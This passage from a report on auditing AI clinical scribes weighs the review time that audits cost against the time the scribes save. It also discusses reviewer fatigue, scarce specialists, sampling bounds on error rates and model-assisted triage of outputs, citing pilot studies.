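The duty falls on the provider, although Article 72 allows some of the data to come from the organisations that use the system. A hospital that runs a proper audit could therefore supply better evidence than the provider can collect. The hospital still has to choose its own sample size, as US brokers do under FINRA's rules. Wang and Wang similarly leave numerical limits to each hospital, but recommend that every limit have a denominator, a time window and a named person who can act on it.

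### Does review cancel the time saved?

Croxford and colleagues call it a paradox that summaries meant to save time take so much time to validate. The problem is worse when the AI system saves little time per output or a second expert reads a large share of the outputs.

Kaiser Permanente estimates that its scribe saved doctors in Northern California nearly 16,000 hours over more than 2.5 million uses, or about 23 seconds per visit. At that rate, the invented group would save about 320 hours a month on its 50,000 notes. A 170-hour audit would take just over half of that time, and 2,995 reviews at ten minutes each would take more than all of it. At ten minutes per review, checking 3.8% of notes would take as much time as the scribe saves.

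Other studies found larger savings, or none. Among those that Wang and Wang summarise, a paediatric pilot found that notes took 2.8 fewer minutes per appointment. At that rate, the hospital could audit 28% of its notes before reviewing used up all the time saved. A small randomised trial in paediatrics found no significant change in note time. In a study of drafted replies to messages, clinicians saved three seconds per reply, so one four-minute review would use up the time saved on 80 replies.

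The objection is strongest against a full second reading of every output. For 50,000 notes, that would take 8,333 hours, 26 times the time saved at Kaiser Permanente's rate. An audit of 1,000 notes would take 167 hours. Even so, saving 23 seconds at a time across thousands of visits doesn't give a hospital money to pay an auditor. Wang and Wang distinguish such gross savings from money a hospital can spend, and advise hospitals to budget for review time separately. Some of the benefits are not time savings. In one pilot they describe, clinicians felt less exhausted although they spent as long on their messages as before.

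Time saved is also a poor reason to skip review when drafts are often wrong. In another study that Wang and Wang summarise, AI drafts cut the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. But 9 of the 11 summaries in a safety sample had at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

### Tired reviewers and scarce specialists

One person doing all 1,020 readings would have to judge about 49 notes every working day, with no time for anything else. Few people could do that carefully for long, especially when almost every note is fine. If four clinicians split the work, each would read about 12 notes a day, which would take two hours. Splitting the work also lets them stay in clinical practice and makes second reviews easier to organise.

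There is little direct evidence on how quickly audit quality declines with fatigue. Wang and Wang name workload and declining vigilance as reasons why human review can fail, and recommend that audits record review time. A hospital that does this can replace the assumed ten minutes with its own figure, and may also notice if the average falls to four minutes even though the notes are no shorter. Bologna and colleagues limited batches to nine answers and randomised the order within each batch. Their physicians found sentence-by-sentence review more demanding than judging whole answers, but less frustrating.

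A shortage of specialists is harder to fix than a shortage of reviewer hours. The only endocrinologist in the UC Davis pilot rated no notes, so the results don't cover that specialty, and obstetrics and gynaecology contributed only four notes. A specialist who can spare ten hours a month can read 60 notes. If none contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. If the system stays unchanged for a year and all 720 notes are clean, the bound falls to 0.42%.

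A hospital can save specialists' time by having nurses, pharmacists or general physicians read the notes first, much as in IHI's trigger tool, and send specialists only those that need special knowledge. But specialists should also read a random share of the notes that the first reviewers approved, since a generalist may not recognise a dangerous dose of an unusual drug. The hospital can also hire outside reviewers. Bologna and colleagues recruited their six physicians through a freelance platform for $25 an hour, but could not rule out that some credentials were outdated or false.

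*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on automated evaluation, proposes that models handle routine assessment and send uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts, whose time is scarce. A hospital would still need specialists to read a random sample of the outputs that the model did not flag as uncertain.
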